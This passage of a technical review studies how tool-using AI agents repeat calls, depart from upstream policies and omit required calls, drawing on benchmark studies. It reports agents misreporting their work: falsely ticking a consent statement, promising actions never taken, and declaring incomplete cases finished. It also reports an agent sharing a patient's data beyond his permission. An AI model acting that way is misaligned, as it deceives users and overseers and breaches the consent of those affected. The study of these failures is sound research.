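Deshpande and colleagues consider the widening pattern justified unless the steps are very small. The request for 100 messages made the earlier request for 50 unnecessary, but the model could not know beforehand that 50 would be too few, and starting small often saves reading. Repeating the request for unread messages would also be reasonable in a real office, where new ones may have arrived.

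GPT-5 and Gemini had similar rates of redundant calls in this test, yet GPT-5 scored 60.1% for correctness and Gemini 14.4%. The link Ye and colleagues reported between repetition and wrong answers may therefore not hold across different models.

### What a repeat costs in time

One extra call can make a roadside controller's decision late. Nazar and colleagues did not time a repeated call, but their worst-case figures allow a rough estimate. The central model takes 222.7 milliseconds to issue its calls and a blockage prediction takes 59.47, for a total of about 282. The next sensor reading arrives after 300 milliseconds, so a second prediction run after the first would probably finish after that reading arrives.

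| Sequence | Time | Within 300 ms? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue calls, one blockage prediction | 282.2 ms | Yes |
| Issue calls, two blockage predictions in sequence | 341.6 ms | No |
| Issue calls, predict, issue again, predict again | 564.3 ms | No |

If every cycle contained two predictions in sequence, the controller would fall 41.6 milliseconds further behind each time. After eight cycles, or less than three seconds, it would be more than one reading late.

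Nazar and colleagues run the beam and blockage specialists in parallel, so the slower of the two determines the total delay. If the hardware could also run two copies of the blockage specialist in parallel at full speed, a duplicate blockage call would add no delay. It would still use computing power, which could matter when one station serves many cars.

Redundant results also slow down later steps in a language model's call loop because the model rereads them. Suppose each result is 1,000 tokens long. After $n$ calls, the model has read the first result $n$ times, the second $n-1$ times, and so on, for a total of $1{,}000 \times n(n+1)/2$ tokens. That is 15,000 tokens for five calls and 210,000 for 20, so four times as many calls require 14 times as much reading. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the smaller model received about 13,100 tokens of results per question but processed 104,400 tokens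 in total, including its instructions and the question.

### Calls the model never needed

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, examined calls on questions that a model can answer alone. They gave 16 models school-level maths problems, eight times each, and classed a problem as simple for a model if it was right at least half the time. The models could then run Python. They averaged 0.93 calls per simple problem, and the specialised model ReTool-32B averaged 3.09. When every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called a tool in 19.8% of cases.

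The calls often came with lower accuracy. Across three groups of models, average accuracy on simple problems was 3.3 to 14.5 percentage points lower with the tool. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the same size as the model that directs ENWAR 3.0 in most tests, fell from 88.6% to 39.4%. Part of the general drop may be an artefact, because Zeng and colleagues appear to have used the same eight attempts to select the simple problems and to measure accuracy without the tool. Lucky attempts would then raise the measured accuracy without the tool, and accuracy would seem to fall even if the tool had no effect. This effect is too small to explain Llama 3.2's drop of 49 points.

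Zeng and colleagues propose that models estimate their own knowledge inaccurately. To test this, they had several models answer each problem 1,024 times without a tool, to measure precisely how often each model could solve it alone. If the models' estimates were accurate, they would call the tool less often on problems they could reliably solve, but the study found no consistent relationship between a model's accuracy without the tool and how often it called the tool. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without the tool.

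After training on pairs of runs to prefer the one with few calls over the one with many, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls and Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer, and accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that most of ReTool's calls were unnecessary, but weaker evidence about why it made them. Such training should reduce calls whether the model misjudged its knowledge or had a habit of using Python. The lack of a relationship between ability and number of calls also fits both explanations.

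### Causes

The best-supported cause is a reward that ignores the cost of calls. When $\lambda$, the weight on cost in the call-loop formula, is zero, a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and training does not penalize a call that does nothing.

Zeng and colleagues saw this happen in training when they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for correct answers. The model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. Some of the increase may have been useful, since accuracy on hard competition problems improved greatly. They then continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call when the answer was correct. In the final tests, the model averaged 1.7 calls, compared with 5.1 under the original reward, and a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 1.1, compared with 2.8. Average accuracy changed by about one point for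 both models.

Zeng and colleagues changed the reward and the number of calls changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Their experiments cover only maths with a Python tool, but Ye and colleagues also cut calls sharply on GAIA, using a reward that penalises calls and counts an exact repeat twice. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models without this specialised training also made unneeded calls in Zeng and colleagues' tests, at 0.86 per simple problem.

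A model may plausibly repeat a read because it has lost track of earlier results, but the evidence is observational. Deshpande and colleagues found repeats after gaps of several turns, which fits this explanation. Truncation is unlikely to explain most of these repeats, because the messages and tickets in a situation averaged only 4,000 tokens, although code files added to that. The earlier results were probably still in the context, and the model failed to use them.

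Deshpande and colleagues also gave the models two memory tools, Mem0 and Zep. Redundancy rose by less than one percentage point, which the researchers describe as a clear increase. The models generally reread the source instead of using the memory tools, so the test doesn't show whether memory would help if they used it. A more direct experiment would place the earlier result at the end of the model's input just before a likely repeat and count how many repeats this prevents.

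Central models or specialists working in parallel can also duplicate work, because none has access to the others' work. Anthropic's early research system sometimes started 50 subagents (helper models) for a simple query. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that subagents duplicated work or left gaps when their instructions were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Anthropic's remedy was to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

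Clear limits are hard to set when a job doesn't divide easily. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic with 16 copies of the model Claude and no central model. Each copy reserved a task by writing a small file, so that no other copy would take it. This worked while there were many separate tests to fix. When the copies began compiling the Linux kernel, they all met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each copy had different bugs to find. His account shows that copies can duplicate work even when they reserve tasks, though it is an engineer's report of one project and not a controlled comparison.

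Another likely cause is that results don't show whether a search is complete. An empty search result may mean that the source doesn't exist or that the query was poor, and Anthropic's early subagents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. They also kept searching after they had found enough. Ye and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models have trouble recognising when they have enough. When they told the untrained 9-billion-parameter model to prefer fewer calls and stop once the evidence was sufficient, calls fell only from 8.3 to 7.0 per question, and the success rate fell from 40.2% to 37.0%. Nobody in these studies varied the results, for instance by adding a line saying that a search had covered every matching record.

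Finally, a model may imitate its own earlier steps. Language models learn to continue patterns in text, so three identical searches in the context could make a fourth more likely. This explanation fits the loops that Yao and colleagues saw in ReAct, as well as the smaller Qwen3.5 model's runs on GAIA, 17.6% of which ended in at least three near-duplicate calls in a row. But a model that is stuck on a hard question, or that overlooks earlier results, would produce the same loops. Researchers could separate these causes by deleting the repeated steps from the context, keeping one copy of the result, and checking whether the model still repeats the call.

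## When departing from an upstream policy is an error

A departure from the upstream policy is harder to judge than a redundant call, which by definition adds nothing. The policy is sometimes wrong, and departing from it then improves the result. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the central model interpreted the recommendation correctly, and whether its choice worked better than the recommended one would have.

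### Four ways to treat a recommendation

In the published ENWAR 3.0 scene, the policy recommended using only the camera to predict blockages. A central model can respond to this recommendation in four ways.

- **Following:** it calls the camera-only version of the blockage predictor.
- **Acknowledged override:** it calls the version that uses the camera and LiDAR, and writes that it is departing from the recommendation because, say, the picture is dark.
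- **Silent ignoring:** it calls the camera-and-LiDAR version without mentioning that the policy recommended something else.
- **Misreading:** it writes that the policy recommended the camera and LiDAR, and calls that version.

A misreading is strictly a kind of ignoring, since the central model doesn't acknowledge departing from the policy, but it needs separate treatment because the fix is different. Stronger instructions to respect the policy won't help a model that already reports following it. Software could instead copy the recommendation into the report so that the model never has to restate it. A misreading is also easy to miss because the model's explanation agrees with its calls. An auditor can find it only by comparing both with the policy's original output.

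Nazar and colleagues' table of 13 difficult situations shows why the policy's original output matters. In the row where the camera and GPS have failed, the system's stated judgement is that LiDAR and radar are degraded and that it should use the camera and GPS. Its final action uses radar and LiDAR, which still work. The system may have misread the situation and a later step corrected the mistake, or the table may contain a typing error. The row doesn't include the policy's recommendation, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

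Agreement with the policy is also weak evidence that the recommendation influenced the central model, which might have made the same choice without it. Engineers could test for influence by changing only the recommendation and checking whether the choice changes.

### The argument for deference

The argument for following the policy has four premises.

1. Engineers trained the policy on precisely this decision.
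2. They measured how often it chooses well.
3. Nobody measured how often the central model chooses well.
4. If two sources disagree and only one has a good record, that one is more likely to be right.

The conclusion is that the central model should follow the policy. Each premise is open to objection.

Training on a decision helps only if the training covered what matters in the case at hand. ENWAR's policy learned in simulation, from a reward based only on accuracy, reliance on degraded sensors and running time. In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PPO, the method behind ENWAR's policy, to train a traffic-light controller to minimise average waiting time. The reward had no term for emergency vehicles, so in one scene the controller gave the green light to the fuller lanes while an emergency vehicle waited.

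The policy's 86.6% rate of optimal choices is an average over simulated episodes. It doesn't measure how often the policy is right when the central model disagrees with it, and it may be a poor guide to those cases because they may be unusual.

Without a measurement of the central model's choices, we can't conclude that it chooses badly. Researchers have compared language models with learned controllers on other tasks, with mixed results. In *OracleTSC* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters controlled the traffic lights at a simulated junction in Cologne. The average travel time was 74 seconds before the model was trained for the task and 52.9 seconds afterwards, which matched strong reinforcement-learning controllers. At a second junction, the average was 146.9 seconds with the trained model and roughly 100 to 120 seconds with the classical learned controllers. These results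 favour deferring to the upstream policy when the central model has not been trained for the decision, as in ENWAR 3.0.

A good score can mislead. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested language models as drivers in a highway simulator, where one reached a success rate of 94% and some beat the reinforcement-learning baseline. However, the models drove very slowly and rarely changed lanes, which the simulator's definition of success did not penalise.

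The fourth premise is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes the two sources. It fails if the central model has relevant information that the policy lacks, such as a report of an approaching ambulance. The argument therefore supports following the policy by default, but not banning departures from it.

### The break-even rule

A departure can change the result only in cases where the two choices differ. Let $p$ be the policy's accuracy over all cases and $d$ the share of cases in which the central model departs. Within those cases, let $p_D$ be the share in which the policy's choice is right, and $m_D$ the share in which the central model's choice is right. The accuracy of the whole system is then

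$$p + d\,(m_D - p_D).$$

Departing from the policy helps only if the central model is right more often than the policy in the cases where they disagree ($m_D > p_D$).

The following constructed examples all use a policy that is right 86.6% of the time and a central model that departs from it in 10% of cases.

| Where the departures fall | Policy right in those cases | Central model right in those cases | Overall accuracy |
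|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all cases | 86.6% | 60% | 83.9% |
| Mostly on the policy's mistakes | 20% | 60% | 90.6% |
| Only where the policy is right | 100% | 0% | 76.6% |
| Only on the policy's mistakes, always with the right answer | 0% | 100% | 96.6% |

In the top two rows, the central model is equally accurate when it departs from the policy, but its departures lower the system's accuracy in one row and raise it in the other. Out of 1,000 decisions, the policy alone gets 866 right. If the central model's 100 departures fall mostly on the policy's mistakes, the system loses 20 right answers and gains 60, for a total of 906. If they are spread evenly across all decisions, it loses about 87 and gains 60, for a total of about 839.

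When there are only two options and exactly one is right, the central model improves on the policy only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. ENWAR's policy chooses among 225 pairs of predictor versions, so the central model and the policy can both be wrong. The central model could then help even if it were right in only 30% of disagreements, as long as the policy was right in fewer.

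A central model that departs from the upstream policy whenever it disagrees makes the policy irrelevant, because the final choice is always the model's own. If the model is right 70% of the time, the system's accuracy falls to 70%. The model can still be useful if it departs only in the minority of cases where it has good grounds to think the policy is wrong.

The formula counts every mistake equally, although some do much more harm than others. Replacing the accuracies with average rewards solves this. Departures then help if they raise the average reward in the cases where they occur. *When Cause Attribution Is Not Enough* (2026) includes both measures in its audit of a system that chooses how to encode images for transmission and can override a default based on signal quality. The system is not a language model.

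| Image collection | Overrides | Harmful overrides | Average change in error per override |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 42 | 81.0% | +0.0086 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 140 | 21.4% | −0.0231 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 77 | 14.3% | −0.0209 |

The same method of overriding hurt results on the digits but improved them on the photographs. The overall loss on the digits was only 0.0006 because there were few overrides and each did little harm.

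Nazar and colleagues could apply the break-even rule to ENWAR 3.0 by testing only the decisions on which the central model and the policy disagree. For each one, they would run both choices in the simulator and compare the rewards. If the central model departed from the policy in 10% of 1,000 episodes, this would take 100 comparisons.

### When the policy itself picks a degraded sensor

ENWAR 3.0 instructs its central model to stay consistent with the policy and to avoid degraded sensors. The model cannot do both when the policy selects a degraded sensor, which happened in 12.9% of the policy's selections in the test.

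The policy may be right to recommend a degraded sensor. Suppose the camera, radar and LiDAR all exceed the 30% limit and only the GPS is healthy. The blockage predictor has an F1 score of 61.7% with GPS alone, compared with 93.7% with a healthy radar. The radar score would have to fall by more than a third before GPS became the better choice. It might well stay above the GPS score with 31% of the radar signal impaired, but probably not with 90% impaired.

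The policy cannot distinguish these two radars if the four flags are its only input, because both produce the same flag. The central model also receives each sensor's percentage of degradation and history, so this is a clear case where departing from the policy could be justified.

The 30% limit is also a compromise rather than the point at which sensors stop working. Nazar and colleagues tried limits from 10% to 100%, and the policy's reward was highest at 30%. Lower limits discarded usable sensors, while higher limits kept sensors that harmed the predictions.

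To use the percentages well, though, the central model would need each version's accuracy at each level of impairment, and Nazar and colleagues don't publish those figures. Without them, the central model's statement that "the radar is only slightly degraded" is a guess, even if it sounds sensible.

The published results also don't show whether the central model should override every recommendation that includes a degraded sensor. Suppose such recommendations make up about 6% of all episodes. Overriding them could raise the system's accuracy from 86.6% to about 93% if they were all mistakes by the policy, or lower it to about 80% if they were all the best available choice.

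The designers have to decide which instruction takes priority, either in the scoring rubric or with a rule in code. Until they do, reviewers can reasonably accept either choice if the central model points out the conflict and cites the level of impairment. Failing to mention the conflict is harder to excuse, because reviewers can't tell whether the model considered it.

### Stated trust and actual choices

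A central model's stated trust in algorithms can be a misleading guide to how it treats a policy, as Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) show in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight language models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

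For six of the tasks, the researchers then had each model bet $100 on whose next prediction would be right, a human expert's or an algorithm's. The model first saw ten past predictions by each, along with the true outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, so the model could find the better one by counting correct predictions. The human was the better predictor as often as the algorithm was, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. When the task was to predict students' performance, they chose it 69.9% of the time. When Bo and colleagues labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, which suggests that the labels "human" and "algorithm" caused the bias.

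In January 2026 they repeated both experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their statistical model implies the following rates of correct bets for a typical task.

| Models | Correct bets when the human is better | Correct bets when the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

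The newer models mostly bet on the better predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The average gap in their trust ratings was close to zero, but all six models now rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The ratings therefore favoured algorithms slightly more than the bets did, reversing the earlier mismatch.

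A central model's statement that it trusts or distrusts the policy is therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. The better bets in 2026 suggest that including a policy's past record in the central model's input may help. But Bo and colleagues had the models choose between two outside predictors, whereas a central model has to weigh the policy's advice against its own judgement.

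### A model that almost always follows

Wang and Vemuri tested that situation in *When the Tool Decides* (2026). The task was to assign each research paper to one of 40 subject categories. The adviser was a *graph neural network*, a program trained to classify items using the links between them, which in this case were citations between papers. The main model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, could get a predicted category from the network before giving its own answer.

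With the tool, Qwen almost completely replaced its own judgement with the network's prediction. Its answers matched that prediction in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the group of papers, but they matched the answers it gave from the papers' text alone only 17% to 37% of the time.

Following the network was not always best. Wang and Vemuri also tested Qwen with a different tool, which listed the known categories of linked papers. The table gives the accuracy of each set-up for papers with few, some or many links to papers in their own category.

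| Links within the same category | Network alone | Qwen with the network | Qwen with linked papers' categories | Qwen with text only | At least one Qwen set-up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

Wang and Vemuri treat the difference between the last column and "Qwen with the network" as the accuracy Qwen loses by deferring to the network. It is 22 percentage points for the papers with the most links in their own category. They write that Qwen left better alternatives unused, but their set-up doesn't fully support this. The tool that listed linked papers' categories belonged to a separate test, so Qwen could not use both that tool and the network. Its only real alternative was to judge from the text, which was much less accurate than the network in all three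 groups. By the break-even rule, following the network every time was better than never following it, and Qwen could have gained only by departing from it selectively.

It is fairer to criticize Qwen for making little effort to find out when to depart from the upstream policy. One of its tools returned a score described as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. Qwen could make up to six calls, but it made only one in 83% of cases.

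Larger versions of Qwen followed the network more closely, with agreement rising from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The smallest version often made its answers worse by departing from the network, so some of the increase reflects better use of the tool. The prompt also told the models to gather evidence with tools before answering, which may have encouraged them to accept the network's result.

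Two models from other developers behaved differently. Mistral-7B agreed with the network on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%, and departing from it lowered their accuracy. The network was right on 49% of these papers, Mistral on 32% and OLMo on 36%. According to the break-even formula, the network's accuracy on the papers where each model disagreed with it was about 36 percentage points higher than Mistral's and about 33 points higher than OLMo's. Some of Mistral's departures may not have been judgements, because the software recorded an answer without a valid category as category 0.

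These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment covers only classification. But it shows that models can follow too much or too little under nearly the same conditions, so neither a high nor a low rate of agreement proves good judgement.

### Language models that can overrule a learned controller

The closest parallel to ENWAR 3.0 is a traffic-light system built by Pang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviews the action of a reinforcement-learning controller and can replace it. Every five seconds, the PPO controller proposes which lanes should get a green light. GPT-4 reads the proposal and a description of the junction, judges whether the proposal is reasonable, and gives a final action. If GPT-4 fails three times to answer in the required format, the system uses the controller's proposal.

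In simulation, the average wait was 16.4 seconds when GPT-4 could override the researchers' controller, against 18.6 under ADLight, another PPO controller. When the researchers added noise and deleted 20% of the sensor data, the figures were 17.0 and 20.6. Emergency vehicles benefited more. With the faulty data, they waited an average of 9.5 seconds, compared with 22.0 under ADLight. However, the researchers' controller wasn't tested without GPT-4 in this comparison, so part of the difference may come from the controller rather than the overrides.

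The quality of the overrides depended heavily on the prompt. Pang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same scene with an emergency vehicle and three versions of the prompt. With the shortest version, GPT-4 mentioned the vehicle but failed to work out which green phase would let the vehicle through. With reasoning steps added, it still favoured the longest queue. It gave the emergency vehicle priority only when the prompt included a rule that such vehicles go first. A programmer could have written that rule directly into the controller, so the result is better evidence for the value of the missing information than for GPT-4's judgement.

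Pang and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-4 endorsed the controller's action and two in which it intervened, but they give no override rate. A search of work on traffic signals, building energy, radio networks and driving found no measured rate at which a language model overrides a reinforcement-learning controller. Shi (2026) gives acceptance rates for a similar design in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, but describes the numbers in the results section as illustrative placeholders for real simulation results. The controller in that design also relies on traffic forecasts instead of reinforcement learning.

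In other systems, the language model doesn't choose when to intervene. Siedler and Gemp (2025), in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, used PPO to train simulated aeroplanes to fight wildfires. During training, a language model periodically took over the steering for up to 300 steps. With one of the two models they tested, the average reward rose from 238 without interventions to 372 when a language model also devised the strategy, and to 438 when the instruction was simply to fly to the nearest fire. The policies were still learning and often wrong, so $p_D$ was probably low and overriding them did little harm. The result is much weaker evidence about overriding a policy after training.

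*Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024) applies a stricter condition to a simulated car. The language model can replace the learned driver's action only in randomly chosen training episodes, and only when another vehicle is too close in time. Code decides when an override may happen, and the language model chooses only the replacement action. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) likewise finds that the most credible designs have a language model propose actions that then go through simulation, optimisation or human review.

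Giving a fixed policy the final decision can also go wrong. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) includes a test with connected robots that reverses the roles, letting a fixed policy override a language model's proposals. The policy did so in 63.7% of all cases, correcting an unjustified proposal in 14.3% and replacing a defensible one in 49.4%. The final actions were right only 35.7% of the time, so the policy's record did not justify deferring to it.

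### Recognising when to depart

To depart from a policy only when it is wrong, a model needs some sign of the error before it chooses. Wang and Vemuri looked for such a sign with a simple rule that used the categories of linked papers instead of the network's prediction whenever those categories were consistent enough. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% for the papers with the most links in their own category. It fell from 29% to 18% and from 44% to 41% in the other two groups, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. Their first run showed an overall gain of seven percentage points, but the gain disappeared when they repeated the test five times.

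They then estimated how much any rule could gain from four common signals, including the network's confidence and the number of links. The best estimates were between a sixth and a third of the possible improvement. The estimates left out the score meant to flag the network's errors, so the score might still have helped.

*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for AI systems that operate a computer through its screen. In its tests, an evaluator could replace the top-ranked action, such as a click, with another candidate. The signals that best separated useful replacements from harmful ones required the screen that the correct action would produce, which isn't available until after the choice. No signal available before the choice was consistently informative, and one measure of confidence did worse than chance for two evaluators.

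Even if no general signal exists, designers can tune the conditions for an override to a particular policy. *Bel* (2026) does this for systems that operate a screen, choosing the thresholds for each policy on a separate set of development tasks. The thresholds then depend on how that policy and its judge perform together.

Another option is to give the policy the information that would otherwise justify a departure. In *Agentic AI for Intent-driven Optimization in Cell-free O-RAN* (2026), a learned policy decides which units in a radio network to switch on. A language-model agent adjusts the penalties for failing to meet users' needs and then runs the policy with the new values, rather than vetoing it. ENWAR's designers could retrain their policy with each sensor's percentage of degradation in place of the four flags. The policy could then distinguish a slightly impaired radar from a useless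 one, and the central model would have one less reason to overrule it.

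## When leaving out a call is unjustified

When a central model leaves out a call, an auditor first has to establish that the task needed it, because the trace contains nothing to compare. If the model instead departs from its upstream policy, the trace shows which call it made, and the auditor can compare that call with the recommendation.

An *unjustified omission* meets three conditions:

1. The task needed something that a call could have supplied.
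2. The model neither made that call nor got the same thing in another way.
3. The trace supports no reason for leaving the call out.

The notation for redundant calls extends to the first two conditions. As before, $N$ is the information, evidence and effects that the task needs, and $G(h)$ is what the calls in history $h$ supply. Let $K$ be what the model can reliably supply by itself. Something is missing if

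$$N \setminus (G(h) \cup K) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that the task needs at least one thing that neither the calls nor the model provided. $K$ differs between models and can include facts and simple sums. It can't include effects, because only a call can cancel a booking, or evidence that a rule requires from an outside source.

Not every missing call is an unjustified omission, and some omissions involve a further fault:

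- **Reasoned exclusion:** the model leaves something out for a reason that the trace supports. Leaving out the badly degraded radar in Nazar and colleagues' scene is an example. If the radar had been only 12% degraded, well under the limit, the same reason would have been false and the exclusion unjustified.
- **Direct answer:** the model doesn't call a tool because it can reliably answer without one.
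- **Early stop:** the model ends the run while required work is still open. This can cause several omissions at once, all with the same remedy, a better test for when to stop.
- **Claimed call:** the model reports a call that the trace doesn't contain, which adds a false statement to the omission. Cao and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-5, which told customers it would carry out an action they had confirmed and then never issued the call.

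### Why omissions are hard to see

An auditor can find a repeated call from the trace alone, but to find an omitted call, the auditor also needs a separate statement of what the task required. The model's plan is a poor substitute, because a model that overlooks a step may also leave it out of the plan.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from banking. A customer reports an unauthorised payment orally. If the bank wants written confirmation, the US rule Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so when taking the report and to give an address. One AI system gives this notice and files the dispute, while another files an identical dispute without giving the notice. A test that checks only the bank's records passes both systems.

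Yu and colleagues wrote 53 *rule cards* to detect the difference. Each card cites a regulation and describes when it applies, what the system must do, and what evidence the trace should contain.

Writing such requirements by hand takes a lot of work. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to derive them from procedural manuals. For instance, the model derived a check that `check_inventory` must be called before `assign_warehouse_picker` from a manual on buying hardware. The model also wrote a separate formal description of each procedure. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, then looked for sequences of calls on which the checks and the description disagreed. After repairs and a human inspection, 285 test tasks remained.

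Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each task. Of the 10,895 checks that failed, 76% failed because a call was missing. This suggests that omitting a call is a common way to break a written procedure, but the figure somewhat overstates omissions because a call with the wrong inputs also counts as missing. The share also depends on how many checks require a call and how many forbid one.

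The outcome of any such audit depends heavily on its list of requirements. When Yu and colleagues rescored one set of GPT-5.4 runs without the checks on how the system submits a form, the share that passed on both result and procedure rose from 0.8% to 18.3%.

### Correct results with a mandatory step missing

In their main test, Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the correct result, but 466 of those (80.1%) failed at least one procedural check. These failures include misleading promises and steps in the wrong order as well as omissions.

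The 80.1% depends largely on a model judge, since 329 of the 466 runs failed only on its verdict. The judge's verdicts matched a human expert's on 88.3% of 120 traces, but the researchers had refined the judge on those same traces, so it may be less accurate on new ones. The other 137 runs broke a rule that ordinary code could check. They make up 23.5% of the runs with a correct result, which is a safer minimum for the failure rate.

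*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses code rather than a model judge to check each action for the patient's permission and for supporting evidence. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker. Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke a rule. The most common fault was a missing permission, in 164 runs.

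In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked him for permission to contact his primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form stating that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, although it had never asked him about this. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, although his permission covered only the primary care office. Asking the patient two more questions would have made these steps legitimate. The same false statement appeared on the form in all 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case.

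The models don't seem to skip such steps to save effort. Among runs that reached every outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same case, the run that broke a rule was still six steps longer on average.

Ignorance of the general rule doesn't fully explain the failures either. The models could open a guide that explained when to obtain consent, and did so in 76% of runs. Permission failures occurred in 29% of those runs and in 39% of the others. The models chose whether to read the guide, so this modest difference may have another cause.

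A list of the specific steps helped much more. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified list of steps for each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. With the list, the models also didn't have to find out whom to contact, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reminder about consent would help by itself.

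Of the 1,053 runs that missed an outcome, 744 (71%) ended early because the model declared the case finished while required work remained. Only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Human reviewers found 717 closing reports that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these (32%) came from incomplete runs.

### Skipped tools in 1,000 short tasks

In these procedures, a rule makes the step mandatory. A call can also be necessary because the model lacks the information. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

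The model needed a tool to answer 750 of the questions. Soni made each tool return a value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, such as a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180, so that the mismatch would show when a model had answered from memory. The other 250 were controls that needed no tool, such as a request to explain how dollar-cost averaging works.

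A set of coded rules and two model judges each labelled every response, and the majority label was used. For questions that needed a tool, the four labels were "correct", "skipped the tool", "ignored the tool's result" and "added invented data". The table shows the results for seven of the 19 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool on a control |
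|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

Skipping tool calls was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models, with an average rate of 19.3%. Llama-3.1-8B ignored results more often. Most of these skips are hard to justify because the instructions specified when to use a tool. The finance prompt, for example, required a call for any specific value and prohibited answering from memory. It also prohibited calls for questions about concepts, so the two Llama models broke that instruction on most controls.

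Oddly, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every control but skipped one on a fifth of the questions that needed it. The labels may explain this. A refusal counts as a skip, and so does a call that the model writes as ordinary text in its answer. At least one judge was also told to count a call to the wrong tool as a skip. So some of Llama's skips are probably failed attempts to use a tool, which would need a different remedy.

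Two other models, which Soni left out of the main comparison, made no valid calls on the questions that needed a tool. In several cases, they still wrote "Per", followed by the name of a tool and a plausible value. The sample answer in the finance prompt begins the same way, so they may have copied the format of a sourced answer. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the lack of valid calls may be partly due to the software that reads tool calls.

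Every task is single-turn, so the model gets one question and one chance to request a tool before it must write its answer. In a longer run, a central model could notice a missing call and make up for it, or forget a step after 30 other calls. Neither can happen here, so the rates are useful for comparing models on this one decision but don't predict how often a central model omits calls in a long task.

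### Prompts that discourage calls

An obvious way to reduce redundant calls is to tell the model to make fewer calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, examined which other calls this instruction suppresses. They wrote arithmetic, factual and step-by-step procedural tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented place that appears only in the tool's database. Without tools, six models from the Qwen and Llama families solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

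The researchers then made tools available and tried five prompts, which ranged from "tool use is mandatory" to "do not use any tools". The main test had 2,250 tasks. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt that described tools as expensive had these average effects per 100 tasks:

| Difficulty | Fewer calls | Fewer correct answers | Calls saved per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 | 6.3 | 9 |
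| Medium | 47 | 7.9 | 6 |
| Hard | 35 | 11.1 | 3 |

The prompt removed more calls from the easy tasks, but it also removed many from the hard tasks, where each lost call did about three times as much damage. A milder prompt, to use tools "only if necessary", changed little, removing six calls per 100 tasks.

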